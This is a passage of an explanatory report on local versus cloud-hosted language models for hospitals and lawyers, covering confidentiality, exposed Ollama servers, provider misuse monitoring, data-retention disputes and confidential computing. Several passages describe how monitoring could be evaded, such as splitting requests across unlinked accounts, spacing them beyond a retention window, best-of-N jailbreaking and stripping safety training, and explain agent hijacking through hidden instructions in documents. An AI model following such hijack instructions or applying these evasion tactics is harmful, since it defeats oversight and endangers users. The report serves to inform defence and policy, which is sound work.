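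*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several open models could answer questions about individual patients accurately without sending data off-site, but some of their mistakes were clinically significant. It recommends them only as support for clinicians. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* proposes that each hospital test models on its own records before using them. It tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks in French, including data extraction and translation.

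Neither the Swiss court nor the Canadian lawyer reports such a comparison, so a law firm has to extrapolate from medical results or run its own test.

### Confidentiality, control and price

Hospitals and courts usually mention confidentiality first when explaining why they run models locally. In Bonn, the data protection and information security officers had to approve the system before doctors could enter patients' names. Lv and colleagues attribute Chinese hospitals' preference for local models partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from records.

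Control is another reason to run models locally. Saint-Luc keeps medical AI on site because vendors' services don't allow the customisation and testing it wants. A hospital with its own copy of a model can also decide when to replace it. At Saint-Luc, doctors from several specialties try each new model before everyone else gets it.

Companies have become more suspicious of providers' promises. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an adviser to companies who describes an "almost allergic reaction" among them. Some executives fear that AI companies will learn their business methods and compete with them, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data. Rob Gregory, a security executive also quoted in the article,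 warns that companies running their own models gain control but take on a lot of responsibility.

Price is harder to separate from these motives. Morgan, whose company makes Ollama, writes that business leaders worry most about where their data goes, but his example of a financial technology company is about money. The company had spent 60% of its annual AI budget in three months, and it cut its token costs by 30% after moving most routine engineering work to open models. A company can save the same way by renting an open-weight model from a cloud host, so the saving explains the demand for open weights better than the demand for local machines. Morgan also says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on their desktops, but the figure doesn't show what they use it for or why.

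By a rough estimate, savings on the assistant can't explain why Saint-Luc bought a $400,000 server. Users sent 20,225 messages in about five months, and with the patient's documents attached, each might have come to 20,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a cloud provider would have charged about $4,000. The server also does clinical coding, model training and research, and Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model for under $50,000. The comparison would be closer with subscriptions, which would cost about $247,000 a year for 1,028 people at $20 a month.

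For a small law firm, saving money may be a secondary reason to run open models. LexBlog's advice to lawyers puts confidentiality first and describes the savings as an "ancillary benefit". A working group at France's Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, found that building tools in house cost much less than hiring contractors and gave the court better control of its data. The group considered both the court's own servers and a secure cloud acceptable.

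No one has measured how much of the demand for open-weight models comes from confidentiality and how much from price. Confidentiality seems to be the stronger reason for hospitals and courts to host models themselves, while ordinary companies turn to open-weight models because of price, wherever the models run.

### When "local" isn't confidential

LexBlog argues that when client information never leaves a machine the lawyer physically controls, the question of who else can reach it "largely answers itself". Nowak and colleagues disagree because a local system still depends on other people's software, and a bug, a wrong setting or a tampered component can leak data.

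Wrong settings leave many local AI servers exposed to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains that a trivial change to one setting opens it to the whole internet. Someone might make that change to reach the model from a phone or another office. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the security firm SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for exposed Ollama servers and found 175,108.

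That total overstates how many servers were open at any one time, because the scans ran for 293 days. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 servers, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity. A separate investigation, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, counted 10,600 exposed servers, about 1,500 of which answered at least one of the two harmless questions sent to them. These counts cover every kind of owner, including hobbyists, so they don't show how often law firms or hospitals leave servers exposed.

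Strangers can use the model on an open server, but they can't necessarily read the owner's files. The danger is greater if the owner has connected the model to a document folder or let it run programs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that nearly half of the servers in the larger count advertised support for such tools. Their owners hadn't necessarily connected any, but a lawyer who wants a model to search her case files would have to connect one.

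Bonn's system has overlapping safeguards in case one fails. The chat program and the model run on an internal network with no route to the internet. A firewall on the server separately blocks outgoing connections, and staff can reach the system only from the hospital's own network. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the software shuts itself down. Automated tests repeat these checks so that an update can't undo the safeguards unnoticed. Monitoring found no outside connections during the one-week pilot. A sole practitioner is unlikely to build all this, but she could follow LexBlog's simpler advice to download the model and then disconnect the machine permanently.

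Some local systems use outside services by design. Saint-Luc keeps its guidelines and procedures on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the assistant searches them by sending a numerical representation of each query. Griot and colleagues say that this service holds only administrative material and that no patient data leave the hospital. The second claim is true only if patients' details are kept out of the queries as well as the documents. Switzerland's ChatTF goes further and can send whole prompts to commercial models after removing names.

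Theft is a simpler risk, since a thief who takes the computer also takes any chats stored on its hard drive. National Magazine's lawyer writes that an offline chatbot leaves no trace except on the hard drive, and that "once deleted, it's gone", but ordinary deletion often leaves recoverable data. Full-disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but a relative or colleague who uses the same account while the laptop is on can still read it. Saint-Luc handles shared access by giving the assistant only the records that the doctor using it already has permission to see.

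An organisation that hosts its own model also holds the logs. Bonn's data protection officer allowed the hospital to keep chats for up to 30 days, the same retention period that angered Anthropic's customers. A court could order the hospital to hand over those chats, just as it could order a lawyer to hand over chats stored on a laptop. The works council, which represents employees, added the condition that the hospital may not collect usage statistics to monitor its staff.

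## What is lost when no provider monitors a model's use?

Companies that host models look for misuse, and they can replace a faulty model or respond to a user in distress. A hospital that runs its own model can still keep logs and check how its staff use it, but a lawyer or a criminal working alone on a laptop has nobody to do this.

### From a request to a ban

Provider monitoring begins with automated checks on each request. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, estimates whether the request breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic runs classifiers on what users send and on Claude's answers, before or after the user receives them. If a classifier finds something serious, the provider can refuse the request immediately. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic blocks requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft in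 this way on its most capable models.

The provider also looks across many requests and accounts. Anthropic uses software that summarises conversations in bulk, so staff can search for patterns without reading them all. Linking one person's requests is harder when they arrive through another company's app, because thousands of people may share one business account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a stable code to each user's requests. The code is a scrambled version of an email address or internal ID, so OpenAI can tell that two requests came from the same person without learning their name.

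Human investigators then review suspicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. The provider can warn the user, suspend or close the account, and tell other companies or the authorities. A banned user can appeal. The provider also uses its findings to improve its classifiers.

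### Why a hundred requests can reveal more than one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 100 things over a month, including a lasagne recipe for thirty people, the cost of hiring a village hall, a poem about a woman called Ruth, and an excuse for being out on Saturday. Anyone might make any one of these four requests, but together they suggest a surprise party for Ruth.

Each request adds a little evidence, and the evidence multiplies:

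odds after n requests = starting odds × (strength of each clue)ⁿ

Suppose the odds that a random user is planning a surprise party are 1 to 10,000, and that someone planning one is 1.1 times as likely as another user to send each request. After one request the odds are 1.1 to 10,000, too small a change to help the provider. After a hundred they have grown about 13,800-fold, to roughly 1.4 to 1, so the user is more likely than not to be planning a party. If the planner splits the requests evenly among ten accounts the provider can't link, the odds for each account reach only 2.6 to 10,000. These numbers are invented, and real requests provide overlapping evidence, so the odds would rise more slowly.

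Misuse can be hard to see for the same reason. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples such as people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. A provider that checks each request and then deletes it can't spot these patterns. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that this is why Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule and why OpenAI is testing an alternative.

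### What providers have caught

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported as child sexual abuse material | 613 | 5,005 |

Most of these bans may not involve dangerous misuse, since Anthropic also bans people for breaking its ordinary terms of service or using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. The eightfold rise in child-safety reports may partly reflect better detection. For the first half of the year, Anthropic describes only matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For the second half, it also mentions classifiers, which can detect new images.

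Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative. About two-thirds of the users had Claude help them develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into, but this was the best predictor of a high risk score. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also devised the score itself, and uses Claude to grade the hackers' skill for it.

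Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic links to state espionage, planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents rewrote the hacker's malware whenever security software detected it. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Another user ran about 300 fake social media accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the United Nations. Anthropic links that operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

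OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Much of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is about fraud. A fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Other fraudsters invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to scams. They used ChatGPT to write in the style of a lawyer and to produce a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. By contrast, the two influence campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) posted about data centres and tariffs, and most of their posts had little or no visible engagement.

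Monitoring often catches people late. The Russian-speaking hacker had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for an AI service to attack more organisations for about three weeks.

### The misuse nobody counts

Nobody knows what share of misuse providers catch, because that would require knowing how much they miss. Published cases don't help much, since Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they "aren't typical misuse".

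In some cases, providers' own checks were apparently not enough to find misuse without outside help. After a tip from OpenAI, Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign that produced political tweets in batches of exactly 50. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

A refusal may also just send someone elsewhere. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also claimed that colleagues had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If the user had written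 the status reports with a local model instead of coming back to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

Even so, people with access to open-weight models don't always use them. The operators of the data-centre and tariff campaigns probably worked from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its services, and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT over a Chinese model. If the reason was quality or convenience, as it might have been, then monitoring can still catch some people who could have avoided it.

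### What people do with open models

Private use of a downloaded model leaves no provider's log, so evidence of misuse has to come from what people share and from tests.

The best-documented misuse is producing child sexual abuse imagery. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes such material, calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate it. They can run these models offline, where nobody moderates their requests. In December 2025 the charity's analysts examined one dark-web forum and found 202 customised models, some of which imitated real victims.

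Offenders on some forums warn each other against using cloud models because a provider might trace them, and certain forums ban members who try to use one. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters people. It also suggests that deterrence achieves less when offenders can use an unmonitored model instead.

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, up from about 7,000 in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. According to the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the video count depends partly on where analysts looked and what the public reported, and the release of open-source video models "may also have contributed". The figures exclude material that offenders keep on their own devices.

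These counts include imagery from all kinds of AI tools, so they don't show how much came from open models. Some of the imagery came from websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and advertised on mainstream social media. Hosting a model offers no protection if the host doesn't care what people do with it. The open models involved can generate images, unlike the one on the blind lawyer's laptop.

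For hacking and biology, the evidence comes mainly from government tests, which measure what a model will do rather than what anyone has done with it. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open-weight Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly available tricks for getting around refusals. But when no malicious purpose was stated, it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

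CAISI treats these results as a minimum because users can remove a downloaded model's safety training. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had already described doing so as relatively easy and cheap. A developer who makes an open-weight model refuse more often may therefore do little to stop determined users.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested a more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3, by having it attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected organisations.

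The evaluators had turned off the American models' usual extra safeguards. Those models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, but the public can use them only with a provider's checks in place.

### What honest users lose

There is much less evidence about what honest users lose, partly because nobody collects it. Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries about dangerous capabilities discovered only after release, when developers can't recall the weights. Ordinary faults present the same problem. Suppose a model tends to drop the word "not" when it reads blurred print. A hosting provider that discovers this can replace the model for every customer the same evening. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version but may have no way to contact the people using the old one. The lawyer's copy will still have the fault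 until she hears about the new version and installs it.

Automatic updates can also introduce mistakes, and a provider can withdraw a model that someone depends on. Withers lists protection against outages and withdrawn models as a benefit of open weights. A lawyer who has tested a local model on her own contracts at least knows that it will stay the same until she replaces it.

A host that keeps records can also notice when many customers have the same problem. Fifty complaints about missing "nots" would suggest a fault in the model, whereas a lawyer who noticed the problem in a single contract might blame the scan. Voluntary reports can help reveal shared problems, as testers' complaints did for NVDA's image describer. But people can report only the mistakes they notice, and blind users miss many. A cloud host that deletes everything immediately also has to rely on voluntary reports.

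Slow fixes matter more when a model can take actions, such as sending email. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in a document to get the model to follow them instead of its user. Lawyers are obvious targets because they read documents their opponents wrote. In tests that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away the user's passwords in a simulated environment.

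Newer open models can resist hijacking better. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although a Just Security article calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". But when CAISI kept refining an attack against it, GLM-5.2 gave way sooner than the American models. If someone invents a new attack, a host can filter it out for all its customers, while the owner of a local model has to learn of the danger and install a defence.

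A local user in crisis also has no provider that could notice and respond. Anthropic has a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or may harm themselves, although its transparency reports don't cover how often the protocol is used or how well it works. A local model may have learned in training to suggest a helpline, but if it responds badly, nobody else will know. Some people, though, may be willing to describe their distress to a local model because nobody else can read it.

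Organisations can restore some of these protections by monitoring their own systems, as the hospital in Bonn can with the chats it keeps. Someone working alone would have to review her own logs.

### What monitoring costs

Lawyers and clinicians spend much of their time on subjects that misuse classifiers are designed to detect. A defence lawyer may need to understand how her client allegedly made a drug, and a doctor may ask how much of a medicine would kill someone. A blind lawyer risks more false alarms than a sighted colleague, because she may have to send a whole evidence file to a model just to read it.

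Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is misuse, and that a classifier flags 95% of misuse and 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than nine in ten flags will be false alarms. These rates are invented too. A real classifier would probably flag a criminal lawyer's innocent requests more often than most people's.

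If a provider reviewed many of a lawyer's requests together, that could help her or hurt her. A month of questions about stab wounds and drug prices might look like a pattern of violence, or the court filings among them might make it obvious that she is a lawyer. To tell the difference, an investigator might have to read her client's file.

No provider has published how often its monitoring wrongly flags lawyers or clinicians. Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025, but that isn't an error rate for all bans, because most banned users didn't appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals continue defensive work that might otherwise look like hacking. A similar programme could help criminal lawyers and toxicologists, but they would have to tell the provider who they are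 and what they work on.

False alarms about images can be especially serious. In 2021 Google closed a San Francisco father's account after he photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The New York Times reported the following year that the police had cleared him but he still hadn't got the account back. Paediatricians and lawyers in abuse cases handle similar pictures. OpenAI scans the images that business customers send through its API, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for a person to review, even if the customer has zero data retention.

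Losing an account is also harder on a blind lawyer than on most people, because she may have to find another service or person to read the file to her while she appeals.

Stored conversations can also leak or end up in court, and the threat reports show how much they reveal. OpenAI describes a user who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". An investigator who opened a lawyer's flagged conversations would see an innocent client's affairs just as clearly. Anthropic explains that, under US law, a government agency can request that the company preserve a user's data for 90 days to give the agency time to seek the legal authority to obtain it.

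## Can a cloud service keep material confidential and still detect misuse?

A cloud service can probably do both for a large organisation that can store its own records and review its own alerts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system in which software looks for misuse across a customer's requests without the provider's staff reading them. Apple and Google process some requests inside hardware designed to keep everyone out, including their own employees. A lawyer who works alone can use Apple's or Google's service if she has a compatible phone, but she may not qualify for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

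### How the dispute began

Until June 2026, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use any of Anthropic's generally available models without having its conversations stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rule that ended this on 9 June. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, initially Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention to use the new ones. Nothing changed for people with ordinary Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

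Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

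According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. CX Today blames privacy rules such as the GDPR, but the GDPR lets an outside company hold data under a suitable contract. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives a more practical explanation. A firm that lets another company store its clients' data has to notify the clients, rework contracts and satisfy its own rules on sensitive material.

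*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions. Forlini reports that in July Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which itself sells AI services, warned companies that they were paying for AI twice, with money and with the knowledge they had to reveal to it.

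OpenAI saw a chance to win these customers. On 19 August it promised to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a way to look for patterns without its staff reading anything. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready.

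### Private Safety Processing

Suppose the blind lawyer's firm has 500 lawyers and connects its software to OpenAI's models through the API, the interface OpenAI sells to businesses. She sends a scanned contract to be transcribed. Under ordinary ZDR, automated checks examine her request in isolation from other requests, and OpenAI keeps no copy.

PSP adds a second check. A copy of the conversation goes into storage the firm controls, and automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a suspicious pattern, OpenAI receives an alert that gives the type of activity and its severity but none of the text. The firm receives the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own records. OpenAI can use its alert to decide whether to act against the firm. A firm that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

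Appealing an alert could be awkward for a law firm. Suppose a firm defending someone accused of murder triggers an alert by asking about poisons. The case file would explain the questions, but the firm may need the client's permission to show it to OpenAI. If the firm shows nothing, OpenAI has little information beyond a category and a severity score. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals among the challenges these designs face.

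Even an alert that contains no text can help identify a client. If a two-person criminal defence firm triggers an alert about drug manufacture the day after a well-publicised arrest, someone at OpenAI could guess which client it concerns. An alert from a firm with 500 lawyers and thousands of clients reveals much less.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says that under OpenAI's approach the vendor has the alert but the customer has to do the work of investigating it. He is quoted in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on PSP in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

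### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system also lets the firm keep the data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the firm's access credentials. Alerts go to the firm's own staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

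This works well against someone using a stolen access key. Their requests can each look ordinary, and Anthropic may not know whether the firm's lawyers often work at three in the morning, but the firm can ask them.

Alerting the customer works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. With PSP, OpenAI at least learns the category and severity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an equivalent signal to Anthropic, although the company says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover customers who have temporary ZDR. A large bank is unlikely to be building a biological weapon, but a criminal could set up a company to get the same privacy. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to vet customers before admitting them, and a bank with a known security department is easier to vet than a lawyer who has only a website.

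The length of the window also matters. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed it, so customers can't work out what an attacker could hide by spreading requests over time. Anthropic also hasn't explained why its original rule needed 30 days. If software can connect only requests from the past month, an attacker could ask for one piece of a plan every six weeks, though this would slow the attack, which offers some protection.

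### What businesses can get in December 2026

The companies' positions are now more alike than their August announcements suggested. The table below draws on OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the 30-day rule. The table leaves out suspected child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI handles separately.

| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Who at the provider may read flagged ones |
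|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard business terms | At OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Reviewers |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nowhere | Nobody |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | Nobody |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | At OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | At OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Reviewers |
| Anthropic, Fable models, standard terms | At Anthropic or its cloud partner, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
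| Anthropic, Fable models, temporary ZDR | Nowhere | Nobody |
| Anthropic, Fable models, EFS | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Nobody, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for Zero Data Retention for a particular customer, with written notice, and move that customer to Private Retention. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead use Safety Retention, which lets people read flagged conversations. OpenAI can therefore impose something similar to Anthropic's 30-day rule on individual customers, though it hasn't imposed such a rule generally.

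Anthropic's exception for customers is also temporary. It lets eligible businesses use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. When Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of restricted models on 9 November, it still said EFS would reach customers in phases from the autumn.

Claude Opus 5.5 isn't on that list, so a customer with a ZDR agreement can use it without any of this. That suits the lawyer, who doesn't need the most powerful model available to read a contract. The dispute matters more to a bank that wants to use Fable to search its software for weaknesses.

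ZDR also depends on which features a customer uses. OpenAI's API has a feature that stores conversations until the customer deletes them, even with ZDR turned on. Background processing stores answers on disk for about ten minutes. To save time on repeated text, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's provider applies its own rules.

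Transcription has unusually good privacy terms. OpenAI's speech-to-text service keeps no misuse logs and no copy of the recording or text, even for customers without zero data retention (ZDR). A doctor who dictates notes through it would still need a business associate agreement, but she wouldn't have to get special privacy terms from OpenAI. If she then asked a chat model to tidy up the notes, that model's terms would apply to the text.

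Images get less confidentiality than text because OpenAI scans them for child sexual abuse material even when a customer has zero data retention (ZDR). The company keeps the images it flags because US law requires it to report apparent abuse. A blind lawyer who submits every page as an image has material scanned this way more often than a sighted colleague who pastes in text.

### Reading what staff cannot read

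When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that "Our employees can't see it" doesn't mean the company's systems can't see it. Software can't practically scan an encrypted contract for misuse without first decrypting it. The text must therefore be readable on some computer, if only briefly, and the firm's privacy depends on who controls that computer and its software.

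The firm's key service could unlock the data each time the scanner requests it. The firm can log every request for the key and can cut off access, but once the scanner has the text, the firm has to trust it to send back only an alert. Alternatively, the scanner could run inside protected hardware that proves which program is running. Tetali argues for using such hardware in safety checks, alongside encryption, because it gives customers stronger guarantees than a company policy can. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has described his company's monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". That arrangement would let customers see where the software runs, but not necessarily what it does.

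OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide for PSP. A firm's security staff should use them to find out which machine unlocks the data, who can change the scanner, and whether an update could add more detail to the alerts. They should ask the same questions about Private Retention. In August, OpenAI described a version of its own storage in which only the customer would have the keys. The documentation now describes encrypted logs that people won't review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that someone at OpenAI could unlock them in some circumstances.

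Customer-held keys also protect only the stored copy of the contract. Under both PSP and EFS, the provider could in principle still read it while the model processes it, unless the model runs in protected hardware.

Both systems also create records that ordinary ZDR avoids. A firm using either one will have an archive of its lawyers' questions, which a court can order it to produce, just like chats stored on a laptop. It is less clear whether someone suing OpenAI or Anthropic could obtain the same archive. US courts can order a party to produce documents under its "control" as well as those it physically holds, and a company whose software can read a customer's archive has some control over it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed this question or published an independent audit of its design.

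### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including its administrators. The user's device also needs some way to know that it is talking to such an environment, which engineers call attestation. Google Cloud describes a version for businesses that works roughly like this:

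1. The user's app contacts the server and asks for proof of what it is running.
2. A chip in the server takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the app sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, and sends the page.
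5. The software decrypts the page there, runs the model and returns the answer through the same connection.

Changing even one line of the program would change the fingerprint, so the operator can't secretly swap in a version that copies everything. But the fingerprint proves only which program is running, so an approved program that copies every page to a hard drive would still pass attestation.

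Apple lets outsiders inspect the software behind Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the server software in a public log, and iPhones won't send data to a server whose software isn't in it. This makes it hard for Apple to give one customer a secret version, because that version would also have to appear in the log. The servers are designed to delete each request after answering it, and Apple gives its own administrators no way to look inside a running server.

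Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, does ordinary processing in an environment based on AMD's chips and runs the model on Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Google says the TPUs have privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical" trusted execution environment. Only software that has passed attestation can run on either type of chip. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar service that uses protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia.

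The technology can also hide a model's weights, so a company could run a closed model in someone else's data centre without giving them away. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference covers this use as well as hiding a customer's data. It describes two ways to protect the AI chips, which do most of the computation. One builds the protection into the chip itself, and the other connects an unprotected chip to a protected area on the server's main processor.

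### What users still have to trust

Outside experts have examined parts of these systems. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 working days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. They covered its overall design, encrypted connections and TPU platform. They didn't cover AMD's protected hardware or the phone apps that use the service, although a fault in either could expose a page. Apple (2026) has published an audit report on Private Cloud Compute for the year to April 2026, but it concerns the controls on provisioning, the process of preparing the service's machines.

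The hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD machines. With some of those keys, an attacker could fake the proof that a server was protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the chip makers don't promise to stop such attacks. But a data centre's operator has that access, so users still depend on its physical security and staff, even though confidential computing is meant to spare them from trusting the operator. The researchers didn't attack Apple's chips.

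Google Cloud is working with Apple to expand Private Cloud Compute onto Google's infrastructure, so more companies may become involved. After TEE.fail, it still matters who can open the server, even though attestation is supposed to make the owner of the building irrelevant.

### Checking for misuse inside the hardware

Misuse checks can run inside the protected environment. NCC Group lists "AI Safety Modules" among the parts of Google's system that it reviewed, along with the software that serves the model. Such checks can block a dangerous request before an answer leaves that environment, without anyone having to read the request.

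Patterns across requests are harder to detect. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, so a check on the server can't compare a new request with earlier ones. Gogia points out that any system needs to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. Apple could add an encrypted history, as PSP and EFS do, but it would then have to explain to customers why their private service was keeping one.

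A compromise is to release only totals. Software in the protected environment could sort many people's requests by topic, add a little random noise to the counts and publish the results. Nobody could tell from them whether the lawyer had asked about poisons. The totals might show that questions about ransomware had doubled in a month, which would help the company improve its filters, but they wouldn't identify anyone to ban.

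Apple may reasonably settle for checking one request at a time, because a phone assistant that summarises messages can do less harm than Fable or GPT-6.2 Astra. The same design would be harder to justify for a model that can break into company networks.

### What a small practice can get

A solo lawyer can't turn on ZDR herself. OpenAI requires prior approval, directs applicants to its sales team and makes approved customers responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. To add PSP, she would also have to set up storage and meet further technical requirements. Microsoft lets only "managed customers", generally organisations with their own Microsoft account team, apply to change its misuse monitoring. Anthropic's sign-up page for EFS, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, has a form to check an organisation's eligibility and states that completing it doesn't guarantee access.

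Price shouldn't be the obstacle. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, although the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for moving data. If the lawyer sent 200 scanned pages a day at one megabyte each, 30 days of scans would take up 6 gigabytes. At about 2.3 cents a gigabyte, storing them would cost around 14 cents a month.

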